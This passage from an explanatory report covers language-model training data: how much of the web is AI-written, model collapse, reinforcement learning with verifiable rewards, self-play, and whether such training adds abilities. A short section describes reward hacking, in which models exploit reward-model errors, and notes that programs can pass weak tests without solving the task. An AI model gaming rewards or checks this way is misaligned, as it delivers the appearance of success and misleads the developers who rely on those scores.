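| Llama, ordinary loss | 65.9% | 59.4% | 6.5 |
| Llama, new loss | 67.8% | 61.1% | 6.7 |
| Gemma, ordinary loss | 67.6% | 60.6% | 7.0 |
| Gemma, new loss | 68.9% | 61.5% | 7.4 |

Models with the new loss scored higher throughout, but they declined just as much. On these tests, the method seems to have improved training in general without making the models more resistant to synthetic text.

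### How much of the web is machine-written

In the Pew Research Center report *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how much machine-written text a developer would find on the web. They ran an AI detector called Open Pangram on 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl collections, dating from January 2021 to July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing.

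The share is higher among new pages. Of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% showed such signs. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those may not be typical.

| Domain | Share flagged, second half of 2022 | Share flagged, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| .org | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The detector is better at measuring trends than at judging single pages. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which were presumably mostly human-written. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, it agreed with the same company's commercial detector on 96% of pages. But most pages are human-written, so two detectors would agree on about 90% by chance. Pew's measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect.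 If the two detectors flagged about the same number of pages, they agreed on fewer than half of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

The definition of AI-generated text matters even more. ITPro's *What is model collapse* cites a 2025 study in which Ahrefs, a maker of search-marketing tools, classified 2.5% of English pages as purely AI-generated and 71.7% as a mixture of human and AI writing. Pew's threshold falls between the two. An article that a person wrote and a chatbot polished may keep all the rare facts that collapse would remove, so counting it as synthetic could exaggerate the danger.

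### Have recent models suffered?

There is no clear evidence that machine-written web pages have made commercial models worse. But the experiments on model collapse used small models and controlled datasets, so they don't show how recent web pages have affected commercial models. Better methods and later training stages could also hide a small loss of quality in pre-training, and some developers, such as DeepSeek, filter out machine-written pages.

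A direct test would train identical models on equal amounts of text from a 2021 crawl and a 2026 crawl, then compare them on human writing that neither had seen. The test would have to include rare words and obscure facts, since a model could get worse at these while its average loss stayed the same. It would also have to separate the effect of AI writing from other changes to the web, such as publishers blocking crawlers.

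The web today is much closer to accumulation than to replacement. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, so developers can still use text from before ChatGPT. But that text can't teach a model about later events. For recent knowledge, the relevant share of machine-written text is nearer to Pew's 35% than to its 10%.

### When model output helps

The rephrasing experiments in the previous section produced gains because they kept the human text, added output from a model that usually knew more, and ran for only one generation. When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, the new text doesn't come from a model that knows more, and the process runs for several generations. Keeping human text in the training data is the best-supported protection against models getting worse. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025)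 shows that, in theory, errors grow exponentially over generations without enough real data.

Filtering model output can help when human text is scarce. Fu and colleagues prove that a model can avoid collapse by filtering its output according to its own confidence. But *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites a study by Qiao and colleagues in which selection sped up collapse because the selected data was biased. A filter that selected for fluent, ordinary sentences, for instance, would remove the rare cases that sampling already tends to lose.

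A check from outside the model is more powerful because it adds information. Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions and gets 60% right. Training the next model on all those answers would teach it the mistakes too. But if a calculator is used to remove the wrong answers first, the remaining set is more accurate than the model that produced it.

Even a perfect check can reduce variety. If the model solves 90% of easy problems but 1% of hard ones, and attempts equal numbers of both, the solutions that pass will include 90 to easy problems for every one to a hard problem. The developer can correct this by having the model make more attempts at hard problems or by keeping the same number of solutions for each problem.

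## Can models learn from their own attempts instead of new text?

Models can learn from their own attempts at a task when a program can check the results. Developers need tasks and checkers instead of human-written solutions, so they can improve a model's mathematics and programming with very little new text. The method still depends on pre-training, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Researchers disagree about whether the method adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The gains are uneven in fields where no program can check the answer.

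### From eight attempts to one update

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, gets a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. A verifiable reward is one that comes from an automatic check. One training step works as follows:

1. The developer gives the model a task, such as adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100.
2. The model writes several attempts, which differ because it draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities.
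3. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, 5,050, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The training software adjusts the weights so that the tokens in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the model's other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on two of DeepSeek's reasoning models, defines the advantage of attempt i as

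Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has one of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

| Attempts that pass, out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
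|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a success most strongly when successes are rare. If every attempt fails or every attempt passes, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

STaR, a simpler method from 2022, discards the model's failed attempts, trains the model on the rest as ordinary text, and repeats the process with the improved model, as *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes. The more elaborate methods are similar. When rewards are pass-or-fail, their updates look like ordinary supervised learning on examples the model writes itself, according to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025).

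### What the method needs in place of text

DeepSeek gave the first full public account of training a large model this way. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The new training used no sample solutions. It produced R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

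| Subject | Questions | Average length (tokens) | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 122 | Answer matches the reference |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | – | Program passes the tests |
| Science | 22,000 | 161 | Correct option chosen |
| Logic | 15,000 | 420 | Answer matches the reference |

The mathematics, science and logic questions add up to about 13 million tokens, roughly a millionth of the base model's pre-training text.

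Good checkers take work to build. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether they are correct. It also did little reinforcement learning on real software projects because testing each attempt takes too long. For some contest problems without public tests, it had a model write the tests. It removed any test that rejected a correct program and chose those that caught incorrect ones.

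The final run for R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, which *DeepSeek-R1* prices at $202,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1.

A base model can learn from its own attempts only if some of them succeed, and its ability to succeed came from text. DeepSeek attributes that ability to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pre-training data. DeepSeek also found many answers by OpenAI's models on the web pages it had used, so R1-Zero didn't learn entirely from its own attempts.

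Successful attempts can become training text for other models. To build R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct solutions from an intermediate model and added 200,000 samples of other kinds. These roughly 800,000 samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek also used them to train smaller models, which learned to reason without going through reinforcement learning themselves.

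### How gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU hours measuring how performance improves with more reinforcement learning. They fitted the share of attempts that pass, R, to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises, and was about 2 for the paper's best recipe. At that value, a model makes 80% of its possible gain by twice C_mid, 94% by four times and 99% by ten times, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

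In the largest run, a model with 8 billion parameters trained for 100,000 GPU hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The ceiling on performance varied with the training method. In one recipe, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer attempts also raised it, although progress was slower at first. A larger model matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher ceiling, so reinforcement learning works better on top of more pre-training.

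These ceilings apply to a fixed set of tasks. Khatri and colleagues trained models on about 52,000 mathematics problems and used extra compute to repeat them, so their results don't show how far new tasks would raise the ceiling. A developer with plenty of compute could run short of good tasks as well as text.

The curves may also be less dependable in other settings. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of predictions from early results depended on the training tasks and the subject tested.

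### Models that set their own tasks

In self-play, a model also produces the tasks. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has one model write short programs and then solve puzzles about them. Suppose it writes a program that doubles the numbers in a list and reverses their order, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 6, 4, 2. This gives three kinds of task: predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a particular output, and write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. A computer runs each program to get the right answer, and rejects programs that are unsafe or give different results for the same input.

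People don't have to write the questions or answers, but a task can be difficult without being useful. A program can be hard to follow just because it is long, and practising on it might teach the model little about anything else.

R-Zero, a 2025 method by Huang, Yu and colleagues, uses separate copies of a model as a challenger, which writes questions, and a solver, which answers them. It has no program to supply the right answer, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If the solver makes the same mistake in five of eight attempts, training reinforces the mistake. The most common answer is wrong more often as the challenger's questions get harder.

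*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to models that answer questions by searching documents. As the solver improves, easy questions earn the proposer less reward, which pushes it towards harder ones. "Zero data" here means no human-written training questions. The system still uses a pre-trained model and a search engine, and takes its answers from the documents it searches.

### Ordinary text as the answer key

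Reinforcement pre-training uses human text to check a model's reasoning. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons in writing before it predicts the next token, and gets a reward if the prediction matches the text. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the model predicts a longer segment. This approach can cover any subject people write about, and no one needs to write questions or build a checker.

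An exact match is a crude test, because text can often continue in several sensible ways. *RLP* (2025) instead measures how much the reasoning improves the prediction:

reward = ln p(next token, with reasoning) − ln p(next token, without reasoning)

If reasoning raises the probability of the true token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69.

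This approach could help a model learn more from each token, though the model would still need human text. Applying it to a whole dataset would take a huge amount of computation. Suppose a model with 0.5 trillion parameters wrote 100 tokens of reasoning before every token in a 10-trillion-token dataset. The writing alone would take about 10^27 operations, over 30 times as many as ordinary pre-training on the same text and twice as many as the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. Developers would have to choose a small share of the text where reasoning is likely to help.

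### Rewards from another model

When no program can check an answer, a reward model can score it. To train one for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of answers. It ran each comparison four times, varied the order of the answers, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers so that the reward model wouldn't favour answers just for being long.

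Reward models still make mistakes, and reinforcement learning pushes the model being trained to exploit those mistakes, which is called reward hacking. In one of DeepSeek's runs, scores from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used reward-model scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, and avoided them for reasoning tasks.

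A model can grade attempts more reliably if it has a reference answer to compare them with. DeepSeek used V3 this way to select some of R1's training samples.

Automatic checks can also reward the wrong thing. A program can pass weak tests by returning the expected outputs without solving the problem. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds in two of eight attempts on average, and the training update would reinforce whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guesses.

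### Does it add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

The dispute over new abilities turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B.

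| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more problems if it gets enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts each. In another experiment, continued training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least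 once in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and for 24 of the 25 problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. They concluded that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. But a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

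Some of the opposing evidence comes from longer training. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the study found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test in which a base model solved 20 of 30 problems with 64 attempts per problem, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. But the test was small and didn't use ProRL's training recipe.

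Cheng and colleagues found both effects when they trained two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. In mathematics, pass@1024 mostly fell. But on BoxNet, a task the larger model rarely solved at first, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%.

They also compared how the larger model solved 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the base model's 16 attempts. Those approaches weren't necessarily new, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

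A model can also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, the model solves the task 35% of the time. This would probably look like a new ability on a pass@64 test, although the model could already do every step.

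*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does build new abilities in this way. At first, though, a model rarely gets a reward for a ten-step task. Easier tasks or a teacher can help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), researchers mixed easier search puzzles with ones the base model had never solved, and the model learned to solve them all. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 after a teacher helped with problems at the edge of the model's ability, though some of that gain may come from the teacher's knowledge.

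Studies of models' internals haven't settled whether this training produces new reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that appeared only after training and treats them as evidence that it does. But some respond to stock phrases such as "we can write", so those may reflect a new writing style instead. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

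*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues, most convincingly, that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes solves a task, reinforcement learning makes it succeed more often. If it can do each step but almost never combines them, it needs easier tasks or examples first. If it can't do some of the steps, it has to learn them another way, usually from more text or a teacher. Most of these studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the largest models may behave differently.

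### How much can one attempt teach?

A common objection is that a long attempt yields little information. An attempt may run to 32,000 tokens, but the check returns only pass or fail, which is at most one bit. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) calculates that k attempts at a task provide at most k bits. In the example with two successes out of eight attempts, the total is about 6.5 bits.

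R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts therefore provided at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or 0.67 megabytes, about the size of a novel. At a loss of 2, each token of pre-training text carries about 2.9 bits, so the base model's 14.8 trillion tokens carried 8 million times as many bits.

One reply is that most of the information in text is irrelevant to any particular skill. A page of mathematics also contains names, dates and arbitrary wording, and a model trained to predict the page has to predict those too. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* points out that a reward separates the useful signal from this noise. A few bits of information can also make a large difference if the model already has the right skills, since it takes only about 10 bits to pick one strategy out of 1,000.

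Another option is to give more feedback on each attempt. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes an attempt and a teacher gives feedback on every token. *SRPO* (2026) claims that such methods match ordinary reinforcement learning with 10 to 100 times fewer training steps. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that counting tokens overstates the benefit, because feedback on many of them changes the model in nearly the same way.

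These replies explain how so little information can greatly improve reasoning, but reinforcement learning still isn't a substitute for text as a source of facts. A model can't discover millions of facts about history or medicine from a few million pass-or-fail results.

### Gains in fields without automatic checks

Training on mathematics doesn't reliably improve a model at other things. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the larger model's training improved its programming, but not all of its other skills.

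Cheng and colleagues explain this with a model in which training makes the strategies that work in mathematics more common in similar-looking tasks too. That helps if the other task calls for the same strategies and hurts if it needs ones that training has made rarer. Training on sample solutions instead had worse side effects, and made the smaller model worse on every test outside mathematics.

DeepSeek's R1 improved most at open-ended answers when its training went beyond checkable tasks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge open-ended answers, reinforcement learning on mainly checkable tasks raised an early version's score from 50.1 to 55.8. Training on more sample answers raised it to 62.1, and a final stage that added rewards from reward models raised it to 87.6. Some of that last gain may not be real improvement, because the reward models and the judge could favor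 the same kinds of answers.

Researchers are now trying self-play in these fields too. *G-Zero* (2026) applies it to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. But if the judge learns only from the models it grades, training could push all three towards answers that people wouldn't favour. For tasks without a reliable check, DeepSeek had people prepare sample answers and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.
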